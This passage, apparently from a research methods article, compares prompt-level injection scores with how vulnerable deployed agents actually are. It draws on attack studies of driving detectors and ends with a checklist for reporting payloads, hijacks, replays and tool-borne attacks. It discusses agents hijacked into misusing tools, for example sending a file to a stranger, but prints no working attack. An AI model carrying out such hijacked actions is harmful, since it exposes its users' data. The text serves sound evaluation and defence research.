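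When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the whole car, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one detector at 25 miles per hour, they rose from 0 to 100 per cent, while the attack's overall success on the detector rose only from 71 to 88 per cent. The original tests had therefore found no violations because the attacks were badly aimed, not because the car was safe. Each zero also came from only ten runs per speed, so even without the aiming problem, the true rate could have been as high as about 26 per cent.

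The malware and driving results apply only partly to agents. A feature list may not correspond to any working file, whereas a saved request is exactly what the model received, so the malware results are a reason for caution about invented prompts more than about replays. A car's tracking software smooths over isolated errors, but an agent may need only one bad tool call to send a file to a stranger. The size of the gap in driving does not predict its size in an email assistant. As in those fields, though, a component score for an agent can mislead in either direction, and the error depends on the particular system and attack.

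### What to report

A study that uses prompt-level scores to predict the vulnerability of an agent should state:

- whether it predicts an order, a rate or the effect of a defence, and how large an error the testers decided to accept before they began;
- the exact model, sampling settings, agent software and tools, with versions and dates;
- who or what wrote the payloads, whether they adapted them to the target, and whether both tests used the same ones;
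- the channel and position of every payload, and what else the model was reading;
- the number of clean runs, attacked runs, deliveries, hijacks and completions, as counts and not only percentages;
- the scoring rule for each stage, and how often it agrees with human readers;
- the results of the live run, the replay and the simplified prompt on the same cases, including how many cases changed in each direction;
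- an interval for every rate and for the final harm rate, calculated by resampling tasks or payloads where several runs share one;
- separate results for models, channels and tasks that played no part in building the test;
- every excluded or shortened run, with the reason, such as a tool error or a spending limit;
- attacks that the prompt cannot represent, such as malicious code inside a tool;
- where other researchers can get the saved requests and tool calls, stored with the code version and a fingerprint of the test set, as Shaw does.
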